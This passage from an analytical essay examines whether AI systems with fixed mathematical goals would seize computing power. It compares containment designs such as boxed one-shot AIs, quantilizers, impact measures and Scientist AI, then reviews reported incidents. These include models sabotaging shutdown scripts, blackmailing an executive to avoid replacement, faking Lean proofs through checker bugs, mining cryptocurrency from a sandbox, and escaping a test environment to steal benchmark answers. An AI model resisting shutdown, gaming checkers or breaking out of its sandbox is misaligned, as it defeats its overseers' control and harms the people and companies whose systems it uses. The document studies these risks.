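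Yudkowsky's reply shows that blackmail is a general problem, but not that it is equally bad for every design. An AI that already knows its goal may change its behavior under blackmail but can stop complying once the threat is gone, whereas blackmailing the deliberators changes the goal itself, which the AI will then try to protect. However, the deliberators are well placed to resist. Another participant argued that they could notice any problem that people notice today, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they knew how to do it well. That participant doubted that blackmail differs from ordinary bargaining with a much stronger opponent, and was more worried about the AI outside the definition. If its designers got its decision theory wrong, it might lose such a bargain and in effect stop trying to find out what the deliberators want.

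## Designs meant to contain the remaining incentives

Some designers try to leave an agent no means of acting on its residual incentives. Others build limits into the goal, make the goal easier to work out, or avoid creating an agent at all.

### A box with a single output

Leake describes QACI's AI as a "one-shot AI". It reads the formula, looks for an action with a high score, returns that action as a string of bits and halts. The builders decide beforehand what to do with the string, such as running it as a command on a Linux computer. Because the AI halts after one action, it doesn't have to take in observations, revise its beliefs and plan around its own later choices, as an AI that acted repeatedly would.

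The AI also can't use its output to get more computing power for its own search, because it halts before anyone runs the command. The formula scores only the string, so a command that seized a data center would score well only if the person in the interval would have rated it highly.

The danger comes before the output, while extra hardware would still improve the search. Leake does not try to stop the AI from wanting to attack its own hardware or exploit software bugs, so the box must be strong enough that the AI can steer things outside only through its output.

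Such a box removes opportunities but not the motive. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) consider a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's inability to think of a particular strategy. A box is this kind of safeguard if its designers overlooked a way out, such as a person who reads the AI's logs while it is still calculating.

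The box also needs a deadline. In the doubling model, an agent that nobody will stop always does better to keep calculating, so a perfectly isolated AI might never return anything. The builders could avoid this by taking the best candidate it has found by a set time. In Leake's dialogue, the designer character argues that the AI can make reasonable guesses about the formula partly because it could ask people for help. A sealed AI can't ask, so its builders would have to accept a weaker answer by the deadline or put a more powerful machine in the box.

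While the box holds, the AI can neither seize hardware nor harm people. It can still tamper with its beliefs, because its memory is in the box with it. The protection also ends once the AI returns its output, which Leake expects to be a program that builds a second AI. That AI is outside the box by design and acts with no time limit, so the person's scoring function has to restrain it. The person could score any program 0 if it would seize hardware or hurt people. But the first AI would have to predict what a more capable AI will do, and if it predicted wrongly, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

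An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, suggests that one decision is enough because the decision can be to run the same AI again with different inputs. This could bring back the incentive to gather computing power through an approved channel. If the scoring function rates "run me again with ten times the hardware" slightly above every finished plan, the AI will return that instruction each time. To guard against unreliable scores, the post also proposes having the person compare two actions in both orders and counting a preference only if the two answers agree. This filters out noise, but not a mistake the person makes consistently.

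### Limits inside the goal

Designers could also write a limit into the goal, so that the score falls to zero if the AI takes more than an hour or uses more than 10^20 operations.

A time limit rules out slow expansion, such as building factories, but not theft. Suppose an agent has an hour and needs ten minutes to break into a data center with 1,000 times its own computing power. In the remaining 50 minutes, it can do as much computation as its own hardware would do in about 50,000 minutes. Without the break-in, it would have only 60 minutes on its own hardware.

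A cap on operations has to specify which operations count. The agent could spend 10^18 operations writing a helper program, then let the helper run 10^25 in someone else's data center. The agent would stay well under the cap if the definition counted only its own processor, but a definition that counted every operation the agent causes would include the computers on which mathematicians later check its proof. The designers have to define a boundary between these extremes mathematically, and the agent benefits from any operations it leaves out. The cap would also make the score depend on physical events, so the goal would no longer be purely answer-only. The agent could then seize resources to make sure that it had not exceeded the cap, as in Bostrom's argument about the finished task.

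Taylor and colleagues ask how to build an agent that does well enough and then stops, which they call mild optimization. One approach is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan whose probability of success exceeds a threshold, such as 99.9%. Bostrom acknowledges that such an agent may think of an extreme plan before a modest one and accept it.

Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by how likely they are to succeed and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%. The fraction is relative to a base distribution, which might describe what a typical person would do. If an action has probability b under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

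b / q.

If a typical person would seize hardware one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. Quantilizing is the best policy if we know only that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, and we assume the worst about which actions are harmful.

The same bound applies to success. If a typical person would settle a hard mathematical question in one attempt out of a billion, the quantilizer will do so in at most one out of ten million. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem, since it is hard to find a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% usually solves the task. Finding one is especially hard for fixed goals like Christiano's, which designers want because people can't work out the answer themselves.

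An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world. In a version by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, the agent summarizes the state of the world in a few key features. It predicts what these features will be if it carries out its plan and what they will be if it does nothing. The penalty grows with the distance between the two predictions.

For an answer-only agent, which otherwise loses nothing when people die, even a small penalty can matter. A penalty of a millionth of its score for killing everyone would be a thousand times the upper estimate of what it would gain from the extra resources. But if people have a 1% chance of shutting it down, the penalty has to be about a hundredth of its score to protect them.

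Impact measures also penalize effects that the designers want. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that has to build a house with little impact. Once the house is built, the AI might keep the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would similarly have a reason to stop mathematicians from reading the proof. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting the effects of achieving the goal, but this would also exempt unwanted consequences, such as the house collapsing years later.

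Caps and impact measures don't discourage belief tampering, and may make it more attractive. Overwriting one's own memory takes almost no computation and changes almost nothing in the outside world, so under either limit, an agent scored on its later beliefs would find tampering easier than honest study.

Mild agents can also build helpers that aren't mild. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success may well accept a plan to build a maximizer, because the maximizer will probably succeed. The self-modification theorem helps little here because it protects an agent's utility function, while satisficing and quantilizing are rules for choosing actions. Taylor and colleagues point out that mild optimization would be much simpler if researchers could stop agents from modifying themselves or outsourcing computation to the physical world. Researchers could then adjust an agent's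 abilities until it did only well enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources.

Taylor and colleagues looked for a solution in research on off switches. Researchers had tried to combine two objectives so that people could switch an agent from one to the other, while the agent had no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. Taylor and colleagues hoped that a way to do this might also remove an agent's incentive to change how much computing power it has. In 2016, however, they knew of no method that met all their requirements even for the switch.

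### Rules for conduct before the goal is understood

Vanessa Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle to apply while an AI is still uncertain about what people want. The AI should act so that the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, is no worse than if the user had handled things alone.

Kosoy considers a user and an AI who share one set of controls, so that either of them can act at each step. Let h be a hypothesis about the world and the user. V_user(h) is how good the outcome would be in the user's eyes if the user acted alone, and V_AI(h) is how good it would be with the AI's help. The principle requires that

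Σ P(h) × max(0, V_user(h) − V_AI(h)) ≤ ε, summed over all hypotheses h,

where ε is a small number. This has to hold whenever anyone measures the outcome.

The sum counts only losses, so a gain under one hypothesis can't make up for a loss under another. Suppose a plan would improve things by 10 under one hypothesis and make them worse by 1 under another, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. An ordinary maximizer accepts the plan because the expected gain is 4.5. Under the Hippocratic principle, the sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the AI must reject the plan if ε is 0.01.

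An AI can always satisfy the principle by leaving everything to the user. Kosoy outlined a protocol that does better, and later revised its details. The user regularly reports how likely the project is to succeed or fail by each future date. The AI learns how the user behaves and takes over for short periods, during which it acts as a quantilizer with the user's behavior as the base distribution and the user's next report as the score.

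The main danger is that the AI could improve the report by corrupting the user, for example with a drug that causes optimism. Kosoy therefore counts corruption as failure. If the user correctly reports a 0.1% chance of failing within the next hour, the user's own behavior has at most a 0.1% chance of leading to corruption in that time. An AI that picks from the top 10% of the user's possible behavior raises that chance to at most 1%. The AI then hands back control, and the cycle repeats.

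A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that the protocol needs people whose estimates of success are well calibrated. In another discussion, someone objected that the AI could advance only through steps that people recognize as good, whereas chess programs win partly by making moves that people misjudge. Kosoy replied that a series of short improvements could still produce much better chess than the user's own, though not as good as an unrestricted program's. Such an AI might lose to an unrestricted rival but still be good enough.

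A rule of this form could help before an agent understands its goal. The agent in the earlier example killed everyone to avoid a 1% yearly threat, even though it saw a 0.001 probability that this would halve its score. If its designers applied the Hippocratic sum to the candidate goals, with leaving people alone as the baseline, killing everyone would add about 0.0005 to the sum. That exceeds an ε of 0.0001, so the rule would forbid it, even though the threat is 20 times as large as the expected loss. But any other candidate goal with a probability of 0.001 could rule out plans in the same way, and the rule might forbid nearly everything.

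In the online discussion of this interval, one participant suggested adapting the Hippocratic principle to QACI without referring directly to anyone's values and beliefs. This is difficult because the principle needs some measure of how good outcomes are, and QACI's score depends only on the output. If the person in the interval wrote the principle into the scoring function, it would restrict the action the AI returns but not what the AI does to people while it is calculating. To restrict that too, the designers would have to give the AI a separate measure of harm, and they chose QACI partly to avoid writing one.

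Kosoy's physicalist superimitation, earlier called PreDCA, does refer to a person's values. The AI searches its model of the universe for its precursors, roughly the agents whose choices were necessary for it to exist. It identifies its user among them, infers the user's goals from the user's behavior, and pursues those goals. The design rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains the theory and its bearing on naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Such an agent describes the universe from the outside and looks for its own computation in it. Leake's formula borrows this outside view.

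Physicalist superimitation gives the AI a goal that scores the state of the world, so if the user cares about other people, the AI has a reason not to harm them. An agent that can locate its own computation in the universe is also less likely to unknowingly destroy the hardware it runs on. But it can just as easily recognize how more hardware would help it, and only the user's values limit how it acquires that hardware.

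The design also depends on inferring those values correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that a system is careful while it is uncertain about people's goals, but the usual incentives return at once if it becomes confident in a wrong answer. For example, a system that was sure people value only the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to give opiates to as many people as possible.

### A definition the AI can evaluate cheaply

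Christiano's 2012 definition requires the AI to reason about centuries of simulated thought. His later version, in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows), defines the goal by the judgments of people living in the real world. Their AI protects them while they gradually work out what they want. A person can leave a judgment to someone in a possible future who has had longer to think, and that person can do the same. The AI has to predict where this chain of delegation leads.

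Christiano explained his reasons in an online exchange with a reader. An AI might become able to acquire power while still unable to reason about the 2012 definition. The new definition relies on predicting how ordinary people behave and how the future will go. Both should be easier, and any power-seeking AI has to predict the future anyway. Christiano also worried that the simulated people in the old definition were so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. He expected that methods for eliciting an AI's knowledge could recover predictions like these, but not mathematical facts far too complex for people to derive.

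An AI that can already make good guesses about its goal gains less from further calculation, so it has less reason to gather computing power for this purpose. It still has a reason to gather other resources, because the people in the definition expect it to defend them and to provide what they eventually ask for, which requires it to acquire enough influence in the meantime. This design deliberately keeps the incentive to gain influence, which other designers try to remove, and relies on people's judgments to direct it. The AI also has a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it would then have nobody to protect.

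Belief tampering remains a problem if the designers define the goal by whatever the AI's predictive model reports, because the AI could raise its score by changing the model. Everitt and colleagues' remedy, having the agent evaluate every plan with its present model, would help. But the designers still need a way to get truthful reports of what the model predicts, which is the problem the 2021 report left open.

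The reader objected that the chain might lead to people in a future that the AI considers very improbable and that is too unfamiliar for it to predict what they would say. Christiano answered that the people should be very similar to those who will actually exist. The reader also asked how anyone could get future people absorbed in their own lives to give an opinion about present decisions. Christiano would ask them only what they want their own future to be like. If the AI couldn't provide that future, this would count against the path that led to these people, and the AI would consider a different one.

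Christiano doubted that this would work in its strong form. People might become wiser and realize that something in their past was bad, yet not report it because the AI would then choose a different path and they would never exist. They might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. A future in which the AI had failed to gather resources would then be rated as highly as any other, so the AI would have no incentive to gather them. He did not see how to restore this incentive without giving up the separation that keeps the AI from gaining by manipulating the people who judge it. He thought many other ways of defining values have even worse problems of this kind.

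### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that has no goal. This system, called Scientist AI, answers questions with probabilities and takes no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another estimates how probable a statement is given those theories. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it.

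The right answer to each question is a conditional probability that follows from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset, so it is the output of a fixed computation. Like Christiano's U, it is usually too hard to compute exactly. An agent whose goal was to report this number accurately would have an answer-only goal and a reason to seize hardware. Bengio and colleagues emphasize that the system's answers keep improving with more computing power. They argue that the system is safe because it is not an agent and doesn't look for ways to become more accurate.

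Training compares the network's predictions with a static dataset and changes only the network's parameters. A prediction's effects on the outside world do not influence training. The system also keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that maximized its long-term accuracy would be dangerous, because it might try to make the world more predictable.

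The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this property of training "consequence invariance" and uses it to answer the objection that accuracy looks like a goal, and that a capable system with almost any goal tends to seek resources. According to the paper, training never favors a predictor for the effects of its use, and developers must not even use accuracy after deployment to choose between saved versions of the network. A predictor that became more accurate by taking over a data center would therefore not be favored for doing so.

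*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to intervene in the world to decide between them, as a human scientist might by running an experiment. The same should hold for mathematics. If asked whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is odd, it would answer 50% and make no further attempt to find out. People could also ask it how QACI's formula would rank two actions, and get an estimate without running an agent that pursues the formula.

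Predictions can still influence the events they predict. A forecast of a bank run may cause one, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the system only on hypothetical questions of the form "what would the probability of this event be if you answered q?", for various values of q. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

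Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to produce goals, but training could still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore proved a bound in their 2026 paper:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is 10^−12 and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

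The bound follows easily from C and R, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages for safety. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong judgments about each, and if each error independently had a 1% chance, all 10,000 would occur together with probability 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors would not be independent in the case people worry about, where one hidden goal could cause all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that they have not shown that R is small in any specific scenario.

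A second safeguard is meant to prevent harm from the answers themselves. Before releasing an answer, the software around the predictor uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a designated harm, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).) The software withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would rise by about 0.70. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of withholding an estimate of whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin.

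Bengio and colleagues suggest that the designated harms include a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor, which could be the system itself. The predictor would then forecast seizures of computing power, and the software would block them. This works only if the designers choose a sensible limit and if individually acceptable answers don't add up to a seizure. The 2026 paper treats the second condition as an extra assumption that developers have to check for each deployment.

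The greatest difficulty is that people want AIs that act. The 2025 paper warns that asking the system for plans could bring back instrumental goals even without a reward, because picking plans that are likely to succeed may work much like maximizing reward. If someone asks for the plan most likely to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an accurate answer might begin with seizing data centers. LawZero says its safety case doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor, although it is currently researching such agents.

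Outside assessments are cautious. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that developers can turn growing capability into better explanations instead of open-ended agency. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the predictor. LawZero itself acknowledges that the predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle.

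The table assumes that each design works as intended.

| Design | Gathering computing power | Tampering with beliefs | Removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with a single output | Blocked until the output, but the motive remains and a successor is free to act | Not affected | Blocked until the output |
| Cap on computing or time | Weaker, but helpers may escape the cap | Not affected, or more attractive | Less to gain in resources, but any threat from people remains |
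| Mild optimization | Extreme seizures are unlikely unless the agent builds a stronger helper | Little affected | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Impact measure | Large seizures lower the score | Not affected, or more attractive | Lowers the score, but a serious threat can outweigh this |
| Hippocratic principle | Limited to what is unlikely to leave the user worse off | Protects the user's reports, not the AI's memory | Forbidden if the expected loss to the user exceeds ε |
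| Physicalist superimitation | Remains, within the user's values | Not directly addressed | Depends on the user's values |
| Christiano's later definition | Less need to calculate, but other resources remain useful | Depends on truthful predictions | Strong reason to protect people |
| Scientist AI | Training doesn't reward it, but agents built on the predictor may do it | Training doesn't reward it | Training doesn't reward it, but the predictor has no concern for people |

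## What tests and incidents with current AI systems show

Nobody has deployed an AI with a formally fixed goal. Current systems are language models, and agents built on them, which developers train on text and rewards and then direct with written instructions. Developers have not written down what such a model should maximize, and nobody can yet determine it from the model's parameters.

Some tasks that people give these models, such as contest problems and theorems to prove, have mathematically settled answers. A model working on one is in much the same situation as an agent with an answer-only goal. A shutdown would keep it from finishing, extra computers might help it, and a faulty checker would let it succeed without an answer. But its task comes from instructions that people can change at any time, and its training has taught it to follow instructions.

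### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage their own shutdown to finish a set of math problems. A 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade covers thirteen models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers it the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far.

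In Palisade's test, each model had to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

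Palisade then added an instruction to the user's message telling the models to allow the shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when Palisade specified that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

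Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The figures may differ because Palisade tested its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, the placement of the instructions affected the result more than most differences between models did.

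Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from the tests, because nothing harmful depended on whether the models shut down and this was a single study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained after the instruction came from Grok 4, so one could read the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also points to a study in which clearer instructions eliminated the behavior.

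These are good objections to a forecast of catastrophe. The argument about residual incentives depends only on the weaker claim that a capable system with an unfinished calculation will sometimes act to keep its computer running. The runs without an instruction fit that prediction. As Thorstad notes, the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

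### The Google DeepMind analysis

The study with clearer instructions, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain why models behave as they do. The team rebuilt Palisade's setup and ran it mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect math problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. After it collected the third, it was told that requesting another would shut it down.

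They tried several versions, with 1,000 runs of each.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| Beforehand, that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| Beforehand, that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
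| To shut down, but only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini's 93% in the first row is the rate at which it failed to comply, not the rate at which it sabotaged the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including submitting the answers early or saving them. In the second version, though, some of the failures were attempts to disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

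The team also read Gemini's written reasoning. In every run where Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, the reasoning justified this by the need to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who is told that picking up the key will end the game and naturally takes this as another puzzle.

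Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a drive to survive. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they warned that resistance might return in a modified test or a larger sample. A perfect record over 1,000 runs is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

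A critic replied in the comments that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the critic's view, the models worked out that a shutdown would keep them from finishing, and gave explicit instructions more weight. An instruction that forbids one harmful means to an end leaves all the others available, and developers can't list them all in a prompt. Another commenter didn't find the original instructions ambiguous, because a student told to let someone take away his pen during a math quiz would not normally hide it.

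One of the researchers answered by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself. He thought the tests gave no evidence of the general kind, and that the narrow kind was much easier to control because developers can write priorities into the prompt. This did little to reassure the critic, because a model that concludes in each new session that it should stay switched on is about as dangerous as one with a lasting tendency to preserve itself.

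The narrow kind is the relevant one for a fixed mathematical goal. The agent that counts primes doesn't value its own existence and protects its computer only until it has an answer. The models in the last row of the table likewise stopped resisting once they had nothing left to finish. The DeepMind results are therefore better evidence for an instrumental incentive than the paper's conclusion might suggest, at least in the runs where the model took the shutdown seriously.

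Clearer instructions work on a language model because its instructions are a large part of what it is trying to do, but they would not work on an agent with a fixed goal, which treats later instructions as evidence at most. Its designers would have to put the priority of shutdown into the goal's definition before launch, which they cannot do if the goal concerns only the agent's answer.

Other experiments suggest that some models also protect themselves when no task is at stake. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

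Research from 2026 is mixed on whether sabotage depends on prompts that stress the importance of the goal. A Google DeepMind team found that sabotage almost disappeared without such prompts, and that businesses almost never write them, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, but saw Google's Gemini 3 Flash disable the shutdown mechanism of a model it had cooperated with. Protecting another model does not help a model complete its own task, so if this behavior is robust, it comes from something instilled in training. In that case, the theory of residual incentives does not predict the behavior, and the behavior is not evidence for the theory.

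### Proofs that fool the checker

Many AI developers train models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A small core program, the kernel, verifies each step. A model can pass this check without proving what people wanted if the formal statement is wrong or the checking process has a flaw.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a search for wrong statements in five widely used collections of test problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The software raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed 398 of them. In one problem, an error in the definition of a smallest period made the assumptions contradict each other. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

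A model that finds such a proof has achieved exactly the formal goal that people gave it, without tampering with anything. People made the mistake when they translated the goal from ordinary language. Designers of a fixed mathematical goal face the same risk, but their definition is far longer and they can't correct it after launch.

Relying on flaws in the checking process is closer to tampering. In 2025, at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the bug let a step report success even though the kernel had never verified the theorem in the ordinary way. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, noted that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on a single tool to check the proofs.

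A larger case arose during the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Its developers rewarded it for proofs that passed a check of the code and kept the target theorem unchanged, but it could freely edit the material around the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that the model's success rate rose sharply around the 80th training step. This made the developers suspicious, and they found that the model had learned to produce fake proofs. They wrote a stricter check, resumed training from that step, and compared the two resulting models on 1,024 training problems.

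| Check | Model trained with the faulty reward | Model trained with the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Code passes and the target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The first model faked 713 proofs that passed the old checks but failed the stricter one. Its training also left it worse at real proofs, of which it produced 286 to the second model's 499. The repair reduced cheating but did not end it, since 203 of the second model's proofs also passed the old checks and failed the stricter one.

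In these cases, models tampered with or exploited a checker. Training rewarded whatever the checker accepted, as in checker scoring, and the models learned to make it accept their output. None of them is known to have edited a stored estimate of whether a theorem was true, which wouldn't have increased the reward because the reward didn't depend on such estimates.

The DeepSeek model may still have held a false belief. Rute suggested that it might have "thought" its step was legitimate, though nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning. If training rewards an invalid step often enough, a model could come to treat it as valid. This would corrupt its judgment without the model deciding to deceive itself, much as Eurisko's scoring method promoted a worthless rule. Researchers could test for such a belief by asking the model, when it has no checker to satisfy, whether its argument proves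 the theorem. Asking whether the theorem is true would reveal less, because most test problems are true statements with known proofs.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a specialist in computer-checked proofs, used a flaw in Lean's kernel to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. This famous false proof doesn't belong with the cases above because, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he did it knowingly, as part of his company's launch, and anyone who reviewed the proof could see the trick. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the flaw let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even under a stricter checking procedure. An independent checker didn't have this flaw, but Kumar showed that the same proof could exploit a separate bug in that checker.

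The two people who wrote the post on the Collatz trick have bet $256 on whether a model will do something similar within a year. The one betting that it will wins if an AI-written proof of a significant result passes the stricter procedure and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before someone finds the flaw. That bettor thinks this is likely because training so consistently produces models that cheat. The other also expects models to cheat, but trusts experts to find the trick quickly because they can examine a suspect proof in so many ways.

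### Agents that use computers nobody gave them

Developers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes running the agent's practice tasks in sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. The developers report that security alerts nevertheless led them to discover that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked it to do either.

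ROME's unauthorized use of computing power to mine cryptocurrency is weak evidence of an incentive to calculate more. The processors were already there for its training, and mining took them away from that work. Mined coins could in principle pay for more computers, but a habit picked up in training would explain the behavior just as well.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits the theory better. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AIs find and exploit security flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. *Your AIs don't do what you want* reports that the models used substantial computing power to look for a way out of the test environment instead of solving the problems. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they accessed the benchmark's solutions.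 The security researcher Doyhenard (2026) writes in *Learning to Cheat* that they took over another company's server to work from along the way, and that no human was directing them.

In this incident, agents with a scored task seized computers because doing so helped their score. The test made a break-in unusually likely, since hacking was the task and the developers had weakened the models' refusals. The models also targeted the server as a base for stealing answers, not for extra calculation. Theft was worthwhile because someone already had the answers. No database contains the output of Christiano's computation or QACI's formula, so an agent with either goal would have to calculate the output or, if a checker scored its answer, attack the checker.

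The incident is more direct evidence about how well boxes contain AI systems. Like Leake, OpenAI's engineers relied on isolation, but their box failed because of a flaw that nobody knew about until the models found it.

### The proofs of 2026 and the old thought experiment

In an old thought experiment, an AI takes over the Earth or the solar system to get enough computing power to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis without any such takeover.

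They worked for about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the general direction. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him. The model was an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so it ran on computing power that Anthropic had chosen to make available.

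OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives more detail about the company's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. It makes clear that people decided how much computing power to use. Staff launched groups of agents on several famous problems on September 1. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours, which led staff to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising target. Staff moved agents over from the other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had around 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first launch.

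The whole effort was expensive for mathematics but used few resources compared with the thought experiment. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) across all the problems, which the programmer Simon Willison priced at $15 million using OpenAI's public rates for a weaker model. At those rates, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

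OpenAI's staff behaved rather like the agent in the doubling model, adding computing power once they had evidence that it would help. The Navier–Stokes group used at most 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times as many as the Euler group. People gave the agents this computing power, so the agents didn't have to take it. To expand to 10,000 copies by itself, a single agent would have had to double about 14 times. If each doubling carried a 0.1% risk of being stopped, its chance of success would have been 0.999^14, or nearly 99%, and an agent that cared only about the proof would have accepted that risk.

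These agents' failure to seize anything is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done with too few computers. OpenAI also kept them isolated and monitored, and gave them a stored copy of the internet. They may have lacked a motive to take more, an opportunity to do so, or both.

The proofs do show that the thought experiment greatly overstated the size of this task. Few people knew this in advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. An agent with similar expectations could have started collecting hardware that it turned out not to need. But an agent that knows roughly how much calculation a task requires, and already has enough computers for it, has little to gain from acquiring more.

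Bostrom's leftover doubt changes little here. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof within a day with several independent programs and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis. The proof could now be wrong only if all these programs have bugs that happen to make them accept it. Kumar showed that one proof can fool two checkers, but he had to design that proof to do so. Writing another checker or studying the argument would reduce the remaining doubt more than adding hardware would.

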